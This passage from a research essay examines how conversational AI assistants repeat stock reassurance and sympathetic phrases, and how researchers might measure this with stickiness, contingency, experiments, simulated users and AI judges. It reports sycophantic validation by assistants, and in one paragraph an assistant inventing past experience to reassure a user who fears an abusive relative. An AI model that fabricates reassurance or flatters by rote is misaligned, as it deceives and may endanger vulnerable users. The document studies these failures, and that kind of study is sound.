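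A few users came closer to noticing a template. One participant said that ChatGPT had "a certain cadence" and compared its attempts to be casual to a father trying to use young people's slang. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines a comment from another user, who noticed that ChatGPT consistently replied "You're correct" to their objections. Both users seem to have formed these impressions over many replies.

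Users can also try to change sympathy that doesn't suit them. Seventeen of Volpato's participants described learning to shape the replies, often by correcting the assistant or giving it more background. One wrote in a diary that Claude's replies left them feeling "unseen", changed the instructions, and reported in the next entry that they felt more seen. The forum writer who asked ChatGPT to stop saying "you're not crazy" had less success.

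These chats also show that a template for single replies doesn't describe whole conversations very well. In 42 of the 75 chats, the assistant asked a personal question within its first three messages, such as what had been making the user feel low. An assistant that asks first can learn whether the user needs comfort. Questions were rare in the replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected, perhaps because those models had only one chance to respond.

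Reassurance could address a user's specific worry and still be unfounded. One participant worried that an abusive relative would find them. The assistant replied that it had "seen many other people" in this position and that none of their abusers had found them, but it had invented this experience.

Volpato's sample probably makes users look more content than they are. People who found AI patronising when they confided in it would be unlikely to keep confiding in it every week, and the study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. Forum posts are biased towards making users look less content.

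### Months with the same coach

Repetitive sympathy was a problem well before large language models. In an early trial, inactive adults talked every day for a month with Laura, an animated exercise coach. Human writers scripted her lines and tried to make each day different, but most participants still found the conversations repetitive at some point, and many then lost the motivation to follow her advice. One participant had been eager to do whatever Laura asked when they still believed that "every response was a new response".

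A later experiment with 24 people aged 55 to 75 tested repetition directly. They talked up to once a day with another animated coach, Karen. In the fixed version, Karen always covered topics in the same order and used the same words, including identical congratulations whenever someone met their walking goal. In the varied version, she used five topic orders, several phrasings of each message and five background pictures. Participants started with a randomly assigned version and switched to the other after a few months.

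People talked to Karen more often in the varied version and were more likely to want to continue, but they walked more in the fixed version. Their step counts also fell faster in the fixed version, however. The researchers suggested that identical feedback might help people form a habit, or that people took the varied coach less seriously because she was more fun.

People found the fixed version more repetitive, but their ratings of its repetitiveness did not reliably rise over the months, and their wish to continue with it grew slightly. This counts against the idea that each repetition adds to the annoyance. However, six people left before the switch, three from each group, and they may have been the most irritated. Karen's praise also depended on the user's step count, which gave it a justification, despite its unchanging wording, that "You're not broken" lacks in reply to an unrelated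 question.

More recent work suggests that warmth can lose its appeal without making people angry. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to AI that sought or avoided a personal relationship with them. Participants preferred moderate warmth to either extreme. The relationship-seeking AI became less appealing with exposure, but people still found it about as helpful. This resembles the fading account, in which people gradually respond less to a familiar comfort. Warmth covers much more than reassurance, though, so the decline may have had little to do with any particular phrase.

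Sympathy might also influence people who barely notice it. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three exercise coaches on WhatsApp over six weeks. All three used GPT-4o and differed only in how much empathy they expressed. Participants struggled to tell them apart, and often rated the coach without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathic versions were associated with a larger average increase in daily steps and a faster rise in people's intention to follow the advice.

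All three coaches asked the same three questions at every follow-up, about the last two days, the planned exercise and how it had felt. This shared routine may have made differences in their sympathy harder to notice. With only 13 participants, the step counts are weak evidence that empathy helped. Neither Li and colleagues nor the other researchers here compared users who received a reassuring phrase once with users who received it many times, so their results can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the assistant's manner.

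## How can the effect of repetition across a conversation be measured?

A rating of one reply cannot show how often its comforting phrase will come back. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's replies contain "you're not broken", and that using it in one reply makes it neither more nor less likely in the next. Over 20 replies, the user can expect to read it four times. The chance of reading it in exactly k replies is

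P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of 20. This comes to 1.2% for never, 5.8% for once and 13.7% for twice. The other 79% of conversations contain the phrase three times or more. A grader who reads one reply has an 80% chance of not seeing it at all.

An average over single replies also doesn't show which users get the phrase. An assistant could reach the same 20% by using it in every reply to one user in five and never with anyone else, and those users would each read it 20 times.

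Checking whether a conversation contains any reassurance doesn't help much either, because nearly every long conversation will. In the example, 98.8% of conversations contain the phrase at least once. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that an AI voice assistant used validation in 94% to 99% of its conversations, whether or not it was arguing for a position. An assistant that validated people once per conversation would get the same figure as one that validated them in every reply.

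The project page for *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* shows a small model's replies to someone who has just lost their job. The first reply includes "You're not alone in this", the second "You're not alone in feeling lost", and the third "You're not alone in this" twice. The person had mentioned shock and a daunting future, but not loneliness. The researchers gave the model the original conversation, in which a human had written the supporter's lines, so it had not seen its own earlier replies. It therefore produced the phrase independently each time, much as the calculation assumes.

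### Repeated words and repeated moves

The simplest way to measure repetition is to count the words that two consecutive replies share. Bigram overlap counts shared two-word sequences, such as "not alone". BLEU-2, a score first used to compare translations, counts single words as well as pairs. Neither would match "you're not broken" with "there's nothing wrong with you". BERTScore is meant to catch such paraphrases by using a language model to compare what the words mean in context.

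Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, looked instead at the ten discourse moves, such as validating and advising. They defined the stickiness of a move T as

P(T in turn t | T in turn t − 1)

where t − 1 is the same supporter's previous turn. If an assistant validates the user in 50 replies, and 30 of the replies that follow them also validate, the stickiness of validation is 0.6.

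The researchers took 322 emotional-support conversations between people and AI models from two collections, WildChat and SENSE-7. These contained 1,719 model replies. For comparison, they used 50 conversations between people, with 315 turns by the person giving support.

| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Bigram overlap | BLEU-2 | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
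| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.134 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.127 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 103 | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

The models reused moves at about twice the human rate, and their word overlap was several times higher. BERTScore hardly differed between models and humans, perhaps because any two replies about the same lost job have similar meanings. Other measures of meaning may detect repetition better. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared simulated group chats with human ones and found that an AI speaker's consecutive messages resembled each other more than a person's did.

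Zhan and colleagues trained a model to label the moves, and its mistakes affect the stickiness figures. It scored 0.82 out of 1 for validation but only 0.59 for reappraisal, which includes "It wasn't your fault". Counts of reassurance based on these labels will therefore miss some comforting remarks and include some that weren't comforting.

The researchers also found that, in 69 conversations whose users had answered questions afterwards, users tended to be less willing to use the assistant again when stickiness was higher (a correlation of −0.287, which accounts for about 8% of the variation). Stickiness had weaker negative correlations with feeling successful, feeling engaged and having a positive interaction, but none of these was statistically reliable. The researchers ran eight such tests, including four on how many new moves each reply introduced. If the tests were independent, chance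 alone would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. Users were not asked whether the assistant had been insulting.

### How much of stickiness is just length?

Longer replies have room for more moves, which raises stickiness even if the supporter has no habits. If a supporter picked two of the ten moves at random for each reply, any given move would have a 20% chance of appearing in the next one, so stickiness would be about 0.20. With 4.5 moves per reply, it would be about 0.45.

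Zhan and colleagues later reported reply length, number of moves and stickiness together, for people and for small Qwen-3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The "random choice" column below is the number of moves divided by ten.

| Supporter | Words per reply | Moves per reply | Random choice | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1.7B model, no extra training | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
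| 4B model, no extra training | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1.7B model, trained for empathy | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1.7B model, also trained to use more moves per reply | 241 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

People exceed random choice by 0.07, and the smallest model, without extra training, exceeds it by 0.06. The number of moves in its replies could therefore explain almost all of the gap between 0.27 and 0.51. The 4B model exceeds random choice by slightly more, about 0.10.

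Uneven use of the moves can raise stickiness too. Suppose an assistant uses each of five moves in 80% of its replies and each of the other five in 10%, so that an average reply contains 4.5. If it chooses independently each time, on average 72% of the moves in one reply will reappear in the next, because most of them are the common ones. In the real conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave advice in 64% to 89% of turns, so a turn with advice would usually be followed by another, just by chance.

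The length problem has also arisen in research on how people echo each other's words. In *Echoes of Power*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011) found that people with less power echoed others' use of common words, such as articles and pronouns, more than people with more power did. They studied arguments before the US Supreme Court and discussions among Wikipedia editors. But long remarks tend to get long answers, and a long answer is more likely to contain any kind of word. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) point out that this would make people seem to copy even words whose second letter is "r". When they allowed for length, the apparent echoing of articles by one side in the Supreme Court data fell to about a fifth of its original size, and the difference linked to status shrank drastically.

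The same correction can reverse a finding about language models. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) examined how often 16 Llama and Gemma models reused the grammatical patterns of the message they were answering. Models trained to follow instructions had 1.56 times the odds of reusing a pattern, compared with versions without that training. When Eberstadt compared replies containing the same number of patterns, that ratio fell to 0.60. The study measured how much models echo the other speaker rather than themselves, but the same correction would suit stickiness.

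### What remains after allowing for length

Another comparison by Zhan and colleagues suggests that length is not the whole explanation for the older models. For each move, they compared how often it appeared after a reply that contained it and after a reply that did not. Longer replies alone would raise both rates. The previous reply made little difference among people but a large difference among the models.

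The gap shows that the models' replies were related to the ones before, but not that one reply caused the next to be similar. Suppose half of a model's conversations are about problems that call for advice, and it gives advice in 90% of its replies there but only 10% elsewhere. Within each conversation, whether a reply gives advice doesn't depend on the earlier replies. When all the conversations are pooled, the model still gives advice in 82% of replies that come after advice, but only 18% of those that come after a reply without it.

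*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that users checked or challenged what an assistant had told them in 28.7% of the exchanges studied. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, the rate was above 70%. Differences between conversations accounted for more of the repeated scepticism than the order of the turns did.

Gao and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the replies within each conversation and measuring again. They found that the length of a remark, at least, depended on the remark just before it. If the same shuffling left stickiness unchanged, the subject or the user would probably explain it. If stickiness fell, neighbouring replies would be more alike than other replies in the same conversation.

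Stickiness also compares each reply only with the one before it. If an assistant alternates between validation and advice for 20 replies, it will validate the user ten times, and the user would notice the alternation long before the end, but both moves will have a stickiness of zero.

Stickiness also doesn't account for whether the move was needed. In one of the human conversations, somebody had lost a promotion. The supporter asked why they felt discouraged, then suggested "Nepotism?", then asked about the race of the person who got the job. Every turn contained a question, so the stickiness of questioning was 1, but each new question responded to something the other person had just said. The human rate of 0.27 isn't a standard of good support either, since an AI judge scored the human replies in this collection lower on empathy than the small models' replies.

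### Few measurements of newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023 or earlier, so their stickiness is weak evidence about current assistants. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026, when OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. It cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5.5, in which the model scored 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But the audit counted excessive praise, agreement and apology, so it doesn't show how often either model reassures people.

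Smaller tests have included a few newer models. In a conversation about grief in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano opened every reply with "Oh friend". When the user wished for someone to say "I lost him too", a larger model replied, "You lost him too". This reply also repeated words, but they were the user's own, and only this user had asked to hear them.

### Does the reassurance depend on the user?

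A better measure would check whether the assistant reassures people more when they are distressed. The difference between the two rates gives its contingency:

contingency = P(reassurance | distress) − P(reassurance | no distress)

Consider two assistants in a conversation of 20 user messages, four of which show distress.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance rate when the user shows distress | 0.90 | 0.60 |
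| Reassurance rate otherwise | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Contingency | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Expected reassurances in the conversation | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected reassurances without distress | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Distressed messages that get no comfort, on average | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Only 21% of A's reassurances follow a distressed message, barely above the 20% of all messages that show distress. For B the figure is 75%, so a user whom B comforts has good reason to think B was responding to something they wrote. Grading only the replies to distressed messages would miss this difference and favor A, which rarely fails to comfort distressed users.

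Contingency can also distinguish assistants that reassure equally often. One assistant might reassure after 20% of all messages, regardless of content, while another reassures after 80% of messages that express distress and 5% of the rest. Both would average four reassurances in this conversation, but their contingencies are 0 and 0.75. Comparing users' reactions to them would help separate the effect of how often an assistant reassures from the effect of whether its reassurance follows distress.

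Researchers should report both rates as well as the difference, because rates of 0.95 and 0.40 also give a contingency of 0.55. Wu and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of replies that contain a phrase where annotators judge it unnecessary or inappropriate. This share would be low for an assistant that never comforts anyone, including people who need comfort.

The hard part is deciding when a user is distressed. If annotators recognise 80% of the distressed messages but wrongly mark 10% of the calm ones as distressed, B's measured contingency would fall from 0.55 to 0.34, although B has not changed. Annotators should judge each message before they see the assistant's reply. If they read "take a breath" first, they may decide that the user needed calming. Anger at the assistant needs its own category, because "I'm NOT PANICKING" may sound like distress but is a bad reason for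 more reassurance.

Distressed people tend to raise different subjects in ordinary chats, so the cleanest test gives an assistant the same request with and without signs of emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) did this with spoken requests, comparing frustrated and neutral voices and wording, and checked the replies for expressions such as "don't worry", "I hear you" and "take a breath". No model detectably changed how often it used them. But the tasks came from an instruction-following test, where even a frustrated person may only want the instructions followed. The list of expressions also included "sorry" and "happy to help", which aren't necessarily reassurance.

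Other evidence suggests that models do respond to emotion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context made replies more cautious and more emotional, often most clearly when the user's mood was negative, but the replies matched the emotion of the user's original post less closely. An assistant can therefore have high contingency and still comfort people about the wrong thing.

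### A proposed experiment

None of these measures of text shows how users feel. The following experiment is a proposal for testing whether repetition itself makes reassurance insulting.

Each participant would name a recent worry, such as a dispute with a landlord, and a practical task that doesn't worry them, such as planning meals. The researchers would randomly choose one of these as the topic of a chat in which an assistant gives 12 replies. They would also randomly assign participants to receive zero, one, two or six reassurances. Those who receive two or six would get either the same sentence or a new wording each time.

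Everything else should stay as similar as possible. Replies without a reassurance would have a neutral sentence of the same length instead. The last reassurance would always come in the eleventh reply, so that people who had read six reassurances and people who had read only one would have read their last one equally recently. Before each reassurance, the assistant would ask worried participants about a new part of the problem, so that there was something to reassure them about, and would ask the others about a practical detail.

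After the last reply, participants would rate separately how respected they felt ("It treated me as a capable adult") and how attentive the assistant seemed ("It took in what I wrote"). They would also rate how much the chat had relieved any worry. Asking these questions after every reply would alert participants to the purpose of the experiment.

The fragility, template and fading accounts of repetition make different predictions. The claim that repetition itself insults people also makes different predictions from the rival claim that poor fit insults them.

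| Explanation | More reassurances to calm users | More reassurances to worried users | Effect of new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility | Respect keeps falling | Respect changes little | No help, and perhaps lower respect |
| Template | Attention falls, while respect may recover | Attention falls if users spot the pattern | Attention falls less, unless users track the move |
| Fading | Neither respect nor attention falls | Each reassurance brings less relief | Relief lasts longer |
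| Repetition itself | Respect falls | Respect falls here too | No help if users track the move |
| Poor fit | Respect and attention fall as misfits add up | Neither falls | Little difference |

The most informative comparison is between worried people who receive one reassurance and worried people who receive six. If those who receive six feel less respected even when the wording varies, unneeded reassurance and repeated wording cannot easily explain the drop. If only calm people feel less respected, repetition probably matters because the assistant keeps misreading them. Adding a group that receives two reassurances would show whether suspicion of condescension peaks early, as it did in the earlier worked example.

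The experiment would need about 4,200 participants. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 175 people in each. To find out whether an effect of that size in worried people is absent in calm people, they would need about 350 in each. Six combinations of number and wording, each with calm and worried participants, make 12 groups of 350. A smaller experiment could leave out the varied wording, but it couldn't test the template account.

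Zhan and colleagues did not test their models in live conversations because participants would have had to share distressing experiences with an AI. Discussing everyday worries instead would reduce the risk of distress, but the results might not apply to people in a crisis. Calm and worried participants would also discuss different subjects, which could affect their ratings. A single chat also could not reproduce months of hearing the same phrase, but researchers could ask whether participants already knew it from other chats or memes.

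### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Language models that play the user would be much cheaper than 4,200 people, but they may not react as real users do. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of simulated user with the real users in 1,000 task-focused conversations and found the simulated users easier to deal with. They expressed joy more often, gave much more positive feedback and disclosed more about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when it played a detailed character. A simulated user this open and positive is unlikely to object to being told "you're not broken".

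Simulated users can also make the assistant repeat its reassurance more. When Gemini and GPT-4o mini talked to copies of themselves in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), their validation grew into loops of mutual affirmation. In a test of reassurance, a simulated user might thank the assistant for its comfort, which could prompt more of it. Both models would then contribute to the repetition, but a researcher could easily attribute it to the assistant alone.

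A repeated question can be a misleading sign of annoyance when an AI assistant plays the user. A person who repeats their question after a paragraph of comfort may be showing that it didn't help, but some of a simulated user's repeated questions would have nothing to do with the comfort. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that ordinary assistants playing users repeated earlier information in 35.8% to 57.4% of turns, compared with 33.3% for real users. UserLM-2.0, a model trained specifically to imitate users, matched the real rate, so the problem can be avoided.

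*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends testing simulated users in two ways. Researchers can replace one customer turn in a real conversation with a simulated one and compare it with what the customer wrote. They can also generate whole conversations, which makes odd strategies easier to see but doesn't show whether the simulator or the assistant caused them. To study reassurance, researchers could apply the single-turn test to real conversations in which people objected to being comforted, and check whether the simulated user objects at the same point.

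Task success is a poor substitute for asking people what they thought of an assistant, because it could change someone's flight correctly and still insult them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people did 165 tasks that a popular benchmark normally gives to a simulated user. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score was only weakly related to how good people thought the assistant was.

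### Can an AI judge recognise condescension?

Researchers also use language models to grade conversations, and these AI judges seem better at recognising obvious condescension than at deciding whether comfort is unwelcome. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), a model playing an older person called a younger one "honey", "kid" or "my dear" in three of the examples. The judge preferred the replies without these words each time, but a reassurance like "You're not broken" contains no such obvious sign. The judge's agreement with human judges over the whole study was only moderate, at 0.447 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

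A judge's instructions can also keep it from finding the problem. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) has its judge choose exactly one main tone for each answer. The options include "supportive and empathetic", for encouraging and validating replies, and "patronizing", for replies that simplify too much or assume low competence. A kind remark that makes a capable adult feel fragile fits both descriptions, so a judge that chooses the first will not record that the remark was patronizing.

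*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to rate condescension and assumed competence separately, along with helpfulness and formality. When the judge compares two replies, the researchers repeat the comparison with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdict changes. This removes errors caused by the order of the replies, but a judge can still consistently prefer replies that users dislike.

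Training a condescension detector on existing examples may not help much. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) uses a collection of texts about vulnerable communities. In one, a businessman suggests that families with money to spare "adopt poor families". That text is condescending towards the people it discusses, whereas an assistant's reassurance is addressed to the user, and whether it is condescending may depend on what the user wrote two messages earlier.

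AI judges' ratings of repetition also differ from those of human annotators. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), the correlations between the two ranged from 0.27 to 0.61. Counting discourse moves with a program would probably be more reliable than asking an AI judge whether a conversation felt repetitive.

The judge that Zhan and colleagues used agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, averaging 0.58 across six qualities. But agreement was only 0.35 for dismissing someone's emotions. The instructions give "Don't worry about it" as an example of dismissal, and "It's completely normal to feel discouraged" as an example of validation, which raises a reply's score. Both phrases are reassurance, so an assistant could improve its score by changing its stock phrase without getting better at noticing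 when somebody needs comfort.

*CompanionBench* (2026) grades emotional validation from 1, for generic warmth that ignores the details, to 10, for a reply that treats the user as an equal and not as "a fragile patient". But the judge applies this criterion only when the user's emotions are negative or mixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that tells a user to breathe when they calmly ask for a dinner recipe. To calculate contingency, researchers would need to have the judge check calm messages too.
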